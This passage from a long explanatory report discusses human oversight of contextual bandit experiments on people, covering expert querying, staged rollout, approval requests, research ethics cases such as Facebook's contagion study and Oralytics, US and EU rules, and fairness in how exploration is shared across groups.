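With $\mathcal{F}_t$ for the set of models, $x_t$ for the context and $a_t$ for the proposed option, the gap is

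$$w_t = \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}_t} f(x_t, a_t) - \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}_t} f(x_t, a_t).$$

Suppose the algorithm proposes a treatment whose success rate for this patient could be anywhere from 55% to 80%. The gap of 0.25 is larger than the threshold $\Delta$, set here at 0.2, so a doctor decides. Later, more evidence narrows the range to between 60% and 75%, and the algorithm acts alone. It always proposes the treatment with the highest upper end, so no other treatment can have a success rate above 75%. The proposed one succeeds at least 60% of the time, so the patient's chance of success is at most 15 percentage points lower than with the best treatment. In general, as long as the true model is in the set, the expected loss from a choice the algorithm makes alone is less than $\Delta$.

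The expert's choice shows which option the expert preferred, but not how good it is. To learn from it, the algorithm assumes that experts choose better options more often, with probabilities proportional to $\exp(\alpha f(x,a))$. A higher $\alpha$ means a more reliable expert. If three treatments succeed 60%, 50% and 40% of the time, an expert with $\alpha = 1$ picks the best one 37% of the time, and one with $\alpha = 20$ picks it 87% of the time. Su and colleagues point out that an algorithm that didn't learn from these choices might never become certain enough to stop consulting the expert.

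The threshold determines how often the expert has to answer. With $d$ features, the number of queries $Q$ is at most

$$Q \le \frac{10\,\beta d}{\Delta^2},$$

where $\beta$ grows with $d$ and with the logarithm of the number of visits. Halving $\Delta$ halves the largest loss the algorithm can cause alone, but it may quadruple the number of queries.

The expert's own mistakes also count towards regret. If they cost $c$ per query on average, the total regret over $T$ visits is at most

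$$cQ + \Delta(T-Q).$$

Su and colleagues guarantee that, with a well-chosen threshold, the algorithm does no worse than LinUCB, an ordinary linear bandit, if $c$ is at most about $d/\sqrt{T}$. For ten features, ignoring constants, that limit is 0.1 over 10,000 visits and 0.01 over a million. An ordinary bandit's average loss per visit falls as it learns, so over a long run only a very good expert improves on it.

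Su and colleagues tested three kinds of expert feedback in a simulation with three options and 300 steps. They report total reward instead of regret.

| What the algorithm receives from the expert | When it stops asking | Total reward compared with LinUCB |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's choice | After about 100 steps | Lower |
| The expert's choice and its result | Within 30 steps | Lower |
| A predicted reward for every option | Within 30 steps | Higher |

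Su and colleagues attribute the low total in the first row to mistakes by the expert who only made choices. But none of the three versions had the very low or negative average rewards that LinUCB had when choosing alone. With a fallible expert, the algorithm avoided the worst results but had a somewhat lower total reward.

In further tests on recorded data about heart disease, medical images and a robot picking up food, the versions of the algorithm that learned from the expert's choices did better than LinUCB, partly because LinUCB's model of rewards fitted the data badly. On the two medical datasets, however, the simulated expert always gave the right answer, which is more than a company can expect from its reviewers. Performance also fluctuated for up to 100 steps after the algorithm stopped asking the expert, so a company shouldn't reassign its experts as soon as the queries stop.

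MixUCB refers a decision to a human expert when its reward estimate is uncertain, regardless of whether the options are acceptable. Once it has learned that a false headline reliably draws clicks, it shows the headline without expert review, so a company would still need to define a set of authorised options. The expert must also answer before the user receives anything, which is feasible in a clinic but not on a news page that must choose a story in ten milliseconds.

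### Learning by imitation first

A company can also run a new system for a while without letting it affect users. Azure Personalizer, a Microsoft service that chose content for other companies' websites and apps, had an "apprentice mode" for this. The customer's application sent a list of options with its existing choice first. Personalizer always returned that first option, so users saw no change, while its model learned to predict the application's choice.

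Microsoft advised customers to switch to "online mode", in which the model makes the choices and explores, once the model matched the existing choices 60–80% of the time. It estimated that reaching this level might take about 50,000 past events. During the apprenticeship the service recorded rewards but, according to Microsoft's setup instructions, didn't train on them. The customer made the switch with a setting in the Azure portal, so a company could make one person responsible for it and use it as a safety check before exploration began.

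Apprentice mode is a good way to find technical faults, such as missing facts about users, but it is much less useful for predicting what will happen after the switch. If the model matches the existing choice 70% of the time, it would show something different on 300,000 of a million visits, and the match rate doesn't measure whether those users would be better or worse off. The log can't be used to find out either, because it contains no results for the other options.

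Microsoft also warned that the mode may have trouble imitating human editors, because the reasons for their choices may not appear in the data. The company suggested recording those reasons as features, such as whether a certain celebrity is in the news, or testing the model in online mode instead. Testing in online mode removes the protection from products where people have been making the choices using their own judgement.

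Microsoft stopped accepting new Personalizer set-ups on September 20, 2023, and lists October 1, 2026 as the service's retirement date. Microsoft recommends an open-source replacement called learning-loop. Developers can easily build the mode themselves, since it only requires returning the existing choice while the model trains in the background.

### Staged release and rollback

Once someone has approved an option, a company can release it to a few users first, then to more if nothing goes wrong. This is standard practice for ordinary software. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks every change to Meta's code and settings. The paper covers software releases, not bandits, but the same procedure applies to both.

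A change usually starts on a test system that receives a copy of real traffic. It then goes to a few servers or a small region, and later to the rest in phases. After each phase, the software compares the changed servers with unchanged ones over the same period, so that a normal evening rush isn't mistaken for a fault. If a check fails, most systems return to the previous version automatically, while some pause and alert an engineer.

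False alarms were the largest ongoing burden. KL and colleagues found that engineers stopped investigating when most alarms were false, and each false alarm also delayed the releases behind it. Over a year, Meta reduced the false-positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7%, partly by letting teams replay a proposed check on 30 days of past data. Most teams never changed the default checks, so improving the defaults helped more overall than helping individual teams write better checks.

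The first stage exposes the fewest people but provides the least evidence. If 1% of users normally complain, a stage with 60 users should produce no complaints or one, and two would be only weak evidence of a problem. For this reason, Meta lets teams skip some checks in the smallest stages.

Checking repeatedly makes false alarms more likely. An ordinary statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate has about a 14% chance of a false alarm if a team checks it at five evenly spaced points. A sequential test requires stronger evidence, so the total chance of a false alarm stays at 5% however often the team checks.

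The team also has to decide which metrics can block a release. These guardrail metrics must not get much worse while the system tries to raise its reward. *AgentX* (2026) describes how Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, uses them when AI agents propose changes to its recommendations. Kuaishou evaluates these changes with A/B tests, not a bandit. People can approve, revise, defer or reject the shortlisted ideas, and a whitelist restricts which settings the agents may change. Severe damage to a guardrail metric blocks a change, while moderate damage sends it to people for review.

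However, a change that does moderate damage can still go ahead if its benefit is large enough. Kuaishou also combines several business goals into one score, so a fall in one doesn't block a change by itself. This prevents random variation from stopping good changes, but it also lets gains on one measure offset losses on another. If a guardrail is supposed to protect users, the company needs at least some limits that no gain can override.

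A company can also use off-policy evaluation to compare a running bandit with a trusted policy. Agarwal and colleagues propose returning to the trusted policy when the bandit's results fall too far below that policy's estimated results. Their service showed these estimates on a dashboard, but they had not yet added the automatic alerts they planned.

Such a rollback rule needs a lot of traffic. In a replay of a day of MSN data, the bandit's policy overtook the editors' ordering after about 65,000 interactions and finished the day far ahead. A rule that reacted to the first few thousand results might have discarded it. At a thousand requests a second, 65,000 interactions take about a minute, but at Complex, which has about 35,000 events a day, they would take almost two days. A bad policy could keep running all that time.

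Changing conditions make rollback less reliable. Users' behaviour shifts while the company compares the new version with the old one, and the data that trained the new version may already be misleading. According to *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026), staged release of models under these conditions has received little formal study. The old version may also be out of date, as MSN's policies were within two days, so a company has to keep its fallback current as well as safe.

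### An approval request for refund complaints

An invented request shows how these controls fit together. A shop's support chatbot receives 10,000 eligible refund complaints a week and currently answers each one with a link to a form. The support team wants a contextual bandit to try three other replies:

- Check the order and tell the customer straight away whether they qualify for a refund.
- Ask what went wrong, then offer a refund or a replacement.
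- Offer a choice between a refund and store credit worth 10% more.

In the first draft, the third reply offers store credit and mentions the refund only if the customer asks. The approver sends it back because customers might accept the credit without realising they could get a refund. A bandit might well have favoured that draft, since it would settle many complaints quickly.

| Item | What the request specifies | What software can enforce | What people must judge |
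|---|---|---|---|
| Options | The three replies, with fixed wording | No other wording reaches customers | Whether the replies are honest and clear |
| Excluded users | Under-18s, orders over $200, and anyone who mentions illness, bereavement or money trouble | Limits on age and order value, if the records are right | Which messages suggest that a customer is vulnerable |
| Largest share | 6% of eligible complaints, or about 600 a week | The limit, counted across all servers | Whether the trial is worth exposing that many people |
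| Reward | Complaint settled, with no further contact for seven days | The calculation | Whether silent customers are satisfied or have given up |
| Harm measures | Complaints about being misled, refunds wrongly refused, and 50 conversations read each week | Counting complaints and comparing refunds with orders | Whether the conversations show other problems |
| Stopping rule | A harm score of 60 stops that reply; one confirmed wrongful refusal stops all three | The return to the form link | Whether a refusal was wrongful, and whether to restart |
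| Approver | The head of customer support, by name | No start without that person's sign-off | Whether that person is competent and impartial |
| Expiry date | November 29, 2026, after four weeks | The return to the form link on that date | Whether to renew the approval |

The harm score is a sequential test. Under the current form link, about 1% of customers complain that the chatbot misled them, and the team wants to detect a rise to 3%. Each reply starts with a score of 1. A conversation that leads to such a complaint multiplies the score by $0.03/0.01 = 3$, and one that doesn't multiplies it by $0.97/0.99$, or about 0.98. After $n$ conversations with $k$ complaints, the score is

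$$S = 3^k \left(\frac{0.97}{0.99}\right)^{n-k}.$$

If a reply's true complaint rate is 1% or lower, its score has at most a one-in-sixty chance of ever reaching 60. With three replies, the chance of at least one false alarm is at most one in twenty. Both limits hold even when the bandit changes how often it uses each reply.

A reply that misleads 10% of customers would typically reach the limit after about 50 conversations, and one that misleads 3% after about 350. If each reply gets a third of the trial, the rule would have a less than even chance of stopping a reply that misleads 2% of customers, twice the normal rate, before the approval expires. The approver should know this before signing, because the term "automatic stopping" suggests more protection than the rule provides.

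Complaints also take time to arrive. If the test waits seven days before counting a conversation, about 200 more customers receive each reply in the meantime, even if the first 50 conversations went badly. The approver could limit the first week to 60 customers in total, then require a week's pause to see the results before allowing the full 600.

### What approval costs

If a reviewer needs four minutes per conversation, reading 50 a week takes over three hours, or about 13 hours for the whole trial, plus the time to write and discuss the request. Delay can do more harm. If the first reply would settle an extra five complaints in every hundred, each week's delay in adopting it for everyone leaves 500 more complaints unsettled. By the same calculation, caution is better if the reply is worse than the form link, but nobody knows which works better when the request arrives.

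Waiting for human approval is a bigger problem in products that change quickly. A headline may be worthless by the time somebody approves it, while a support reply stays useful for much longer than the day its review takes.

Supporters of approval respond that only options outside the approved set need review. In the refund trial, the bandit may use one reply more often, drop another or bring it back without further approval, as long as it stays under the 6% limit. The reviewers' workload therefore depends on how often someone proposes a new option, and hardly at all on the number of customers. MSN's editors were already choosing stories before the site used a bandit, so approving its options added little work.

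This argument is convincing when the options are few and stable, but approval has to cover more than wording. A contextual bandit might learn to offer store credit mainly to customers who seldom question what a shop tells them. Each reply would still be on the approved list, but the approver never considered this use of it. The approver should therefore specify which facts about customers the bandit may use and which groups may receive each reply. Approval should also lapse when the refund rules change, because the change may make an approved reply false.

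Small edits raise a similar problem. If a reply has five parts and each part has four approved versions, the system can produce 1,024 different replies. A reviewer can read the 20 parts in a few minutes, but two acceptable parts may be misleading together. If a language model writes the replies as it goes, the reviewer has no list of parts to check.

The value of approval also depends on who gives it. The head of customer support, for example, may have more money left in the budget when fewer customers claim refunds, and no software setting can correct for that conflict of interest.

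## The case for outside review, consent and law

Because of such conflicts of interest, some supporters of approval want people outside the company to have a say too, whether review board members, users or legislators. Medical and university researchers have worked under such arrangements for decades, but companies mostly haven't. This difference led to a public dispute in 2014, when a Facebook researcher and two colleagues from Cornell University published an experiment on the site's users.

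### Facebook's emotional contagion study

Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, tested whether emotions spread through the posts that people read. The experiment covered 689,003 people for a week in January 2012. Facebook's News Feed already showed each person only a selection of friends' posts. For the experiment, Facebook also left out some posts containing positive words for one group and some containing negative words for another. Each time a person loaded the feed, each post with such words had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the person's user ID. Two control groups lost a similar share of posts at random. The experiment was an A/B test rather than a bandit, because the results didn't change who saw what.

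| Posts left out | Positive words in people's own posts | Negative words in people's own posts | Words written, compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Down 0.10 percentage points | Up 0.04 points | 96.7% |
| Negative | Up 0.06 points | Down 0.07 points | 99.7% |

The participants wrote about 122 million words, or roughly 177 each, so a fall of 0.1 percentage points means about one fewer positive word for every six people. The effect on volume was larger: people wrote 3.3% fewer words when positive posts disappeared. The software only counted words, and a person can write less cheerfully without feeling worse. But a tiny average effect doesn't rule out a serious effect on a few people.

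The dispute was mostly about consent. Facebook didn't tell participants about the experiment or give them a way to leave it. Kramer and colleagues wrote that the experiment was consistent with Facebook's Data Use Policy, and that users gave informed consent by accepting that policy when they opened their accounts. Cornell's review board had decided that the project fell outside its programme because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes.

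The journal, PNAS, requires its authors to follow the Common Rule, the US government's rules for research on people. Inder Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, responded to the criticism with an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. He wrote that Facebook, as a private company, was not obliged to follow the Common Rule, and that the editors had considered the paper appropriate to publish. But he was concerned that Facebook's methods might not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

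In Facebook's defence, the missing posts remained available on friends' own pages, the experiment didn't affect private messages, and the company changes its ranking all the time. These facts make serious harm less likely, but users still hadn't given informed consent, because someone who accepts a general policy learns nothing about an experiment that the company hasn't designed yet. Some of the anger may have come from a dislike of experiments as such, but many people would also object if a company deliberately made everybody's feed gloomier.

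### Three principles for systems that experiment by themselves

People designed the Facebook experiment and decided when it would end, but in *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016) considered systems that choose and run experiments autonomously. The five researchers presented the work under Microsoft's name, and Bird had also co-written the paper on Microsoft's Decision Service. They warned that companies were already trying such techniques on a massive scale, and that the risks had received less attention than the Facebook controversy. They were especially concerned about services that large populations depend on, such as transport and health care.

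Bird and colleagues applied the three principles of the Belmont Report. Respect for persons means protecting users' autonomy, beneficence means minimising the risk to them, and justice means distributing that risk fairly.

It is hard to protect users' autonomy when they can't detect the experiment. A reader who gets a poor headline can't tell whether the system was exploring or had wrongly predicted her interests. She can't object to an exploratory choice or avoid the next one unless the site tells her that it explores and gives her a setting to turn exploration off.

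For beneficence, low regret isn't enough, since regret leaves out any harm that the reward doesn't measure.

The principle of justice applies when exploration falls more heavily on some groups than others. Suppose a contextual bandit needs 1,000 exploratory showings in each language group to learn what that group likes. If each person receives at most one, it explores on 0.2% of a group of 500,000 but on 20% of a group of 5,000. The smaller group may also gain the most from the learning, because the old system had little data about it. The principle doesn't determine how much extra risk that benefit justifies, so somebody has to judge. Bird and colleagues warned that some common ways of reducing ethical problems are hard to apply to these systems.

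### Why bandits strain ordinary review

A review board usually reads a protocol before a study starts. If 200 people will receive one treatment and 200 another for six weeks, the board knows how many people face each risk and when the study will end. With a bandit, the board can't know these numbers in advance because they depend on results that haven't come in yet. Twenty yes-or-no facts about each user create over a million possible contexts, and the chance of receiving each option may differ in every one. A product bandit may also have no end date.

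Changes during the study are an even bigger problem. Under the Common Rule, researchers need approval before they change an approved study, except to remove an immediate hazard. MSN's news bandit got a new model every five minutes, so it would have needed 288 approvals a day if each new set of probabilities counted as a change.

A board can instead approve the learning rule and the limits on what it may do. The new probabilities are then part of the approved plan, but adding an option or a new kind of participant changes the plan. The board needs more technical knowledge to do this, but it doesn't have to predict what the algorithm will learn.

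### Oralytics and its protocol

One example is Oralytics, an app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth properly. According to Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles took part between September 2023 and July 2024. A contextual bandit based on Thompson sampling decided twice a day for 70 days whether to send each patient a prompt. It used the same kind of reward model as HeartSteps, an earlier project that prompted people to be physically active.

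The review board of the University of California, Los Angeles, approved the protocol and the consent procedures. The National Institutes of Health funded the trial and requires researchers to register a trial's design in advance. Trella and colleagues treated the algorithm as part of that design, so they wanted to avoid improvised changes to it.

| Part of the trial | What the team fixed in advance | What the algorithm could change |
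|---|---|---|
| Options | A prompt or no prompt, with messages from three prepared categories | Which of the two it chose each time |
| Context | Time of day, recent brushing, recent prompts and app use the day before | How much each fact affected the choice |
| Reward | Brushing quality, minus a charge for prompts likely to become a burden | Nothing |
| Probability of a prompt | A lower and an upper limit | Any value between them |
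| Learning | An update every Sunday from all participants' data | The estimates in the reward model |

*Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022) describes how the team had prepared this design with data from an earlier study of 32 people that lasted 28 days and sent no messages. The team then ran a pilot with ten participants.

The penalty in the reward applied only when the algorithm sent a prompt to someone who had recently received many, and it could be larger if that person was already brushing well. A bandit otherwise optimizes only the immediate reward, so the penalty was a way to account for people growing tired of prompts.

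Ordinary Thompson sampling can push the probability of a prompt almost to 0 or 1. Oralytics used a curve that stays between the limits $L_{\min}$ and $L_{\max}$. With $x$ for the estimated advantage of sending a prompt, and $b$, $c$ and $k$ for constants that set the curve's shape,

$$\rho(x) = L_{\min} + \frac{L_{\max}-L_{\min}}{\left[1+c\,e^{-bx}\right]^{k}}.$$

The algorithm averaged this curve over the plausible values of $x$ to get the probability of a prompt. If the limits were 0.2 and 0.8, a participant with 140 decision times would receive between 28 and 112 prompts on average, whatever the algorithm learned. A review board can check a range like that before the trial begins.

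The limits were mainly meant to help the researchers analyze after the trial how sending a prompt compared with sending none. The lower limit makes the algorithm send some prompts that it predicts will be useless. This is a small burden when the prompts are about toothbrushing, but giving people a drug that was predicted to be useless would be much harder to justify.

### What went wrong, and who noticed

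The research team monitored its own trial. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024) sort failures by severity in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*. Red failures affect participants' experience or the scientific value of the data, yellow ones stop the algorithm from learning or personalising, and green ones only need to be recorded for later analysis. Staff checked daily how many prompts each participant had received, and software emailed the engineers about other failures.

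In *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation*, Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) report that they did not find the algorithm sending an unreasonable number of prompts in this trial or in MiWaves, a trial of an app to reduce cannabis use. Ordinary software faults caused more trouble. The Oralytics algorithm went down twice for two days each time, affecting 23 participants in November 2023 and 24 in January 2024. Their phones used prompt schedules the app had already saved. When the algorithm couldn't read its database, it gave each prompt a 50% chance of being sent. On another occasion, the central software sent some participants blank schedules because it hadn't waited long enough for the real ones. Staff noticed that few people had prompts scheduled, and engineers fixed the fault on the next business day.

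MiWaves, which enrolled 122 people aged 18 to 25 in 2024, had a more worrying failure. On the first day, the team removed some fraudulent participants without updating the algorithm. The participant lists no longer matched, so some people received the treatment meant for somebody else. The developers corrected this within a day. Trella and colleagues rate the failure yellow, which is reasonable when the treatment is a prompt in an app, but the same mistake with medicines could be dangerous.

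In another breach, faulty synchronisation delivered messages to ten Oralytics participants outside the intended 70-day period. Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026) excluded these participants from their analysis in *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*. They attribute the fault to the connection between the participants' devices and the study's systems, not to the algorithm. The length of a trial is one of the simplest terms that a board approves and a participant accepts, and approving the algorithm alone doesn't protect it from faults in other software.

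Fixing the design in advance also preserved a mistake. The trial timed its prompts by the usual brushing times that participants gave at the start. Gullapalli and colleagues found that in 47.6% of the 1,808 half-day periods with both a prompt and brushing, participants brushed before the prompt. The algorithm could learn whether to send a prompt but could not change when it was sent.

Trella and colleagues found evidence that the algorithm learned to favour evening prompts for people who had been brushing for only about 28 seconds, had received few prompts and hadn't opened the app the day before. To check whether this was due to chance, the team simulated the trial 500 times as if prompts made no difference in that situation. The real trend stood out from the simulations, but another apparent trend, about mornings, didn't. These findings don't establish that the app improved anyone's dental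 health.

In the follow-up trial, the chance of a prompt is fixed at 50%, and software adapts only the timing, by predicting each person's habits rather than by bandit exploration. Among the first 20 people to finish, 58.8% of the scheduled times fell within the three hours before brushing, compared with 48.8% of the times participants had supplied themselves. The team corrected the error by changing the design between trials, which protects the evidence but did not help the first group.

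### American research rules and the DETOUR Act

Oralytics had to meet these requirements because of who ran it and who paid for it. The Common Rule covers research on people that participating federal agencies conduct or fund, and it defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. It normally doesn't cover a company that tests headlines with its own money to improve its own site, but it could cover a university team that runs the same test with a federal grant. Separate rules cover trials of drugs and medical devices, whoever pays for them. A 2002 Maryland law also requires anyone who does research on people in the state to follow the federal rules.

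The Common Rule lets a review board waive consent if the risk is minimal, the research couldn't practicably be done without the waiver, and the waiver wouldn't harm participants' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, researchers explain the study to participants afterwards. A board might have let Facebook's experiment proceed on these terms, perhaps with fewer people or without anyone whose posts suggested depression. Outside review would at least have made someone other than Facebook consider those changes.

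The Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction (DETOUR) Act, an American bill, would have required online services with more than 100 million monthly users to get each user's informed consent before dividing users into groups for behavioural or psychological experiments. Accepting a general service agreement would not have counted as consent. The company would also have needed an independent review board, and would have had to tell users at least every 90 days about any experiments on them that were meant to increase engagement or sales.

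Senators introduced versions of the bill in 2019, 2021 and 2023. None became law, and the 2023 version lapsed in January 2025 when that Congress ended. The bill's wording suits A/B tests better than bandits. A bandit that makes a new choice at every visit may never put users into lasting groups, so a company could argue that the consent rule didn't apply.

### European rules on testing and large platforms

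The EU's AI Act has rules for testing high-risk systems on people before release. High-risk uses include hiring, credit and education, but not the choice of news headlines or checkout pages. If a company wanted to try a résumé-screening bandit on real European applicants before selling it, Article 60 would require it to:

- submit a test plan to the national authority and obtain approval, which in many countries it can assume after 30 days without an answer
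- register the test and finish within six months, with one possible extension of six more
- have qualified people oversee the test, and make sure that they can reverse or disregard the system's decisions
- obtain informed consent and let participants withdraw at any time without giving a reason.

Article 61 requires the company to tell participants the purpose of the test, how long it will last, any inconvenience it may cause, and how to ask for a reversal of the system's decision before they consent. The company must also date and document their consent and give them a copy. There is a limited exception for law enforcement. Asking for consent would be delicate with a hiring bandit, because an applicant may fear that she won't get the job if she refuses.

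These articles cover tests before release, whereas most bandits explore in products already on the market. The Act treats high-risk systems that keep learning after release in much the same way as the Oralytics protocol treated its algorithm. A change that the provider specified at the original assessment doesn't count as a substantial modification and needs no new assessment.

*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law took effect on July 27 and postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. They now start on December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. Articles 60 and 61 are in a different chapter, which the original Act scheduled to apply from August 2, 2026. In the meantime, a company may face stricter conditions under the Act for testing a hiring tool than for releasing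 it, because the main duties on release haven't started.

The Digital Services Act is more relevant to social media. Since 2023, it has applied to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess systemic risks, including risks to mental well-being, minors and elections, every year and before deploying any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must keep the supporting documents for three years and give them to regulators on request.

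Article 34 doesn't require users' consent or define "critical impact". Introducing a bandit to rank a whole feed might qualify, but a week's test on a small share of users might not. The platform first decides whether a change qualifies, although outside auditors and the European Commission can examine that decision later. Unlike rules that apply only to experiments, Article 34 also covers changes that the platform releases to everyone at once.

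### Consent to every small variation

The most practical objection to consent is that platforms run too many experiments to ask users about each one. If a platform included a user in 100 tests a week and each notice took 20 seconds to read, she would spend about 33 minutes a week reading them. Most people would click "agree" without reading, as they do with terms of service.

Asking for consent can also bias the result. If Facebook had told people that it would hide their friends' cheerful posts, they might have written differently just because they knew. The people who agree to a test may differ from those who refuse, so an option that works for volunteers could fail for everyone else.

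Supporters of consent can reply that it needn't cover each choice separately. Oralytics participants joined a trial once, and the algorithm then made up to 140 decisions for each of them. A company could likewise describe the kinds of options its bandit may try, the information it uses and the limits on exploration. One agreement could then cover months of choosing among approved support replies, but the company would have to ask again before going beyond that description, for example by letting the bandit use customers' medical information.

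For low-risk tests, a visible setting that turns exploration off may be enough. People who use it would receive the baseline policy while still benefiting from what the system learns from others. The risk would fall more heavily on people who never look at their settings, so when a test could do real harm, this setting isn't a good substitute for asking for consent.

### Whether rules would lead to secrecy

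The other main objection is that heavy duties may lead companies to keep their experiments secret. Facebook was criticized for a study it published, while companies that run similar tests without publishing them avoid criticism. A rule that applies only to published research would give them another reason not to publish. Outsiders might then learn about internal tests only through lawsuits, such as those against TikTok. Companies can also move their tests to places with weaker rules, a form of the regulatory arbitrage discussed in *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology* (Mollen, 2024).

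This is a good argument against making the duties depend on publication, but a weaker one against outside review in general. A rule can apply to any test above a certain level of risk, published or not, and a regulator can receive the results in confidence. The Digital Services Act already does part of this by requiring platforms to keep their records for regulators.

Deciding what should count as an experiment is also difficult. Linnet Taylor argues in *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* (Issues in Science and Technology) that social media and generative AI companies constantly experiment on people without institutional checks. She wants the definition to include digital and data-driven testing, because its effects no longer stay within one visible group. Her examples range from payment systems in refugee camps to the release of ChatGPT. A definition that broad would include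 almost every software update, which is more than any review board could handle.

### Review in proportion to risk

Research boards already adjust their work to the risk. Under the Common Rule some low-risk studies are exempt, and a single experienced reviewer can approve certain others without a full meeting. A similar system for companies might look like this:

| Experiment | Review before it starts | What users receive |
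|---|---|---|
| A bandit that orders approved headlines | One registration of the rule and its limits | A general notice and a setting to turn exploration off |
| A bandit that tries new replies to refund complaints | One outside reviewer | A notice that the replies are on trial, and a way to reach a person |
| Any test that may worsen people's mood or health | A full outside board | A request for consent, unless the board finds the risk minimal and accepts an explanation afterwards |

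As with an authorised option set, the company would need a new review only when it went beyond the terms of the first one. Outside review can still go wrong, as a disputed University of Zurich experiment on Reddit users showed.

Companies would also have an incentive to put their experiments in the lowest category, so an outside auditor would have to check a sample. If a company registers 1,000 low-risk tests a year and 50 of them belong in a higher category, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. If only one of the 1,000 is dangerous, the chance of including it falls to 6%. The auditor would also need complaints from users and reports from the company's own staff.

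## Whether good averages hide harm to particular people

Suppose a trial's users lose 10,000 minutes in total. That could mean 10,000 people lose a minute each, or ten people lose nearly 17 hours each. If the system measures loss in minutes, its regret is the same either way.

Defenders of exploration usually count the total loss, as most bandit algorithms do, and compare it with what later users gain. Critics ask who bears the loss and whether anyone can undo it. A reader soon forgets a dull headline, but a freelancer can't get back a contract she missed during a test, and withdrawing a harmful feed doesn't reverse its effect on someone who has spent a month with it. The two sides can disagree about whether a trial was acceptable even when they agree on every figure, such as the 50,000 failures that a 5% limit can permit.

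### How the average can rise while a group loses

For example, a site with two headlines might get 900,000 visits from a large group of readers and 100,000 from a small group. The table gives the click rates.

| | Large group | Small group | All visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline A | 6% | 2% | 5.6% |
| Headline B | 4% | 5% | 4.1% |

The site has been showing headline B to everyone and now introduces a bandit that ignores context. The bandit settles on headline A. Apart from the clicks lost while it learns, total clicks rise from 41,000 to 56,000, but the small group's clicks fall from 5,000 to 2,000. The bandit then has no further regret, because its regret is measured against the best single headline, which is A. A conservative limit on total clicks wouldn't prevent the small group's loss, because the total rose.

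A contextual bandit that knows which group a visitor belongs to can give each group its better headline. But sharing a system with a larger group can leave a small group worse off. Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018) prove this in *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* for rewards that are weighted sums of features. They also prove that, in a certain sense, no algorithm can avoid it.

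A calculation with UCB, separate from their proof, illustrates how this can happen. Suppose a help site has a general article that solves the problem for 60% of readers in any group, and a new article in a minority language that solves it for only 40% because the translation is poor. After 10,000 visits from the majority, the general article's UCB score is about 0.64, which is its average of 0.60 plus a bonus of 0.04. The translated article has a large bonus because it has no record, and if its average stays at 0.4, roughly the first 310 minority visitors all receive it.

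If the minority had used the site alone from the start, UCB's estimates for both articles would have been uncertain, and it would have shown the worse, translated article to only about 65 of the first 310 visitors. The majority's data therefore raises the expected number of failures due to the translated article from 13 to 62. The minority alone would also have been shown that article 310 times, but only after about 10,000 visits. In other cases the majority's data helps the minority, for instance when it shows that an option available to both groups is bad.

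### Three ways to share the cost

The site with two headlines now uses a contextual bandit that shows A to the large group and B to the small one. An editor adds headline C, which will turn out to have a 4% click rate in both groups. In this example, the site needs 10,000 showings of C before it can reject it, and results from either group count equally. Each showing of C loses an average of 0.02 clicks in the large group, where the current headline has a 6% click rate, and 0.01 in the small group, where the current rate is 5%.

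An algorithm that only minimises total loss will try C entirely on the small group, because the site already serves those people worse and they have less to lose from the experiment.

Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, propose a different rule. They compare each group's loss with what it would have lost by learning alone, and choose the split that makes the product of the groups' savings as large as possible. Alone, the large group would lose 200 clicks on C and the small group 100. If the large group receives $n$ of the 10,000 showings, the product is

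$$(200 - 0.02n) \times 0.01n,$$

which is largest at $n = 5{,}000$. Each group then saves half of what it would have lost alone.

A third possibility is to give every visit the same chance of exploration.

| Rule | Large group's visits that get C | Small group's visits that get C | Clicks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total loss | 0% | 10% | 100 |
| Largest product of savings | 0.56% | 5% | 150 |
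| Equal chance for every visit | 1% | 1% | 190 |

Baek and Farias prove that policies with the lowest regret can be arbitrarily unfair, while the extra loss from their own rule is limited. They tested the rule on dosing data for warfarin, a blood thinner, with patients grouped by race or age. But a rule that is fair between groups can still be uneven between individuals. In the example, a visitor from the small group is nine times as likely to see C as a visitor from the large one.

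For headlines, an equal chance for every visit seems the easiest rule to defend, since it loses only 90 more clicks than the rule that loses the fewest, and the site can explain it in a sentence. It is less suitable when the same option could harm one group more than another. Any rule that balances groups requires the company to know who belongs to each group, which may mean collecting data on race or health that users would rather not provide.

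### When one worker's loss is another's gain

A test can also leave the average unchanged because some people lose what others gain. Suppose a website for freelancers tries a new search ranking that moves 50 people up and 50 down. Those who move up gain two jobs a month each, and those who move down lose two. Total bookings stay the same, so the team running the test may conclude that it did no harm.

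*The Experimental Hand* (Rahman, Weiss and Karunakaran, 2023) studies freelancers who discovered that a large online labour platform was experimenting on them. The experiments changed the systems they used to find and keep work. Workers objected to the lack of notice and consent and to losing control over their own work. Someone who doesn't know that a test is running may spend weeks trying to find out what she did wrong, or change how she works to suit a rule that will soon disappear.

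The study is about platform experiments in general, so it isn't evidence about bandits in particular. It describes workers' experiences and doesn't measure how much income they lost. But it weakens the argument that people who dislike an experiment can simply leave. A reader can easily switch news sites, but a freelancer who leaves a platform may lose the ratings and reviews that bring in her work.

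### TikTok's holdback of a safety feature

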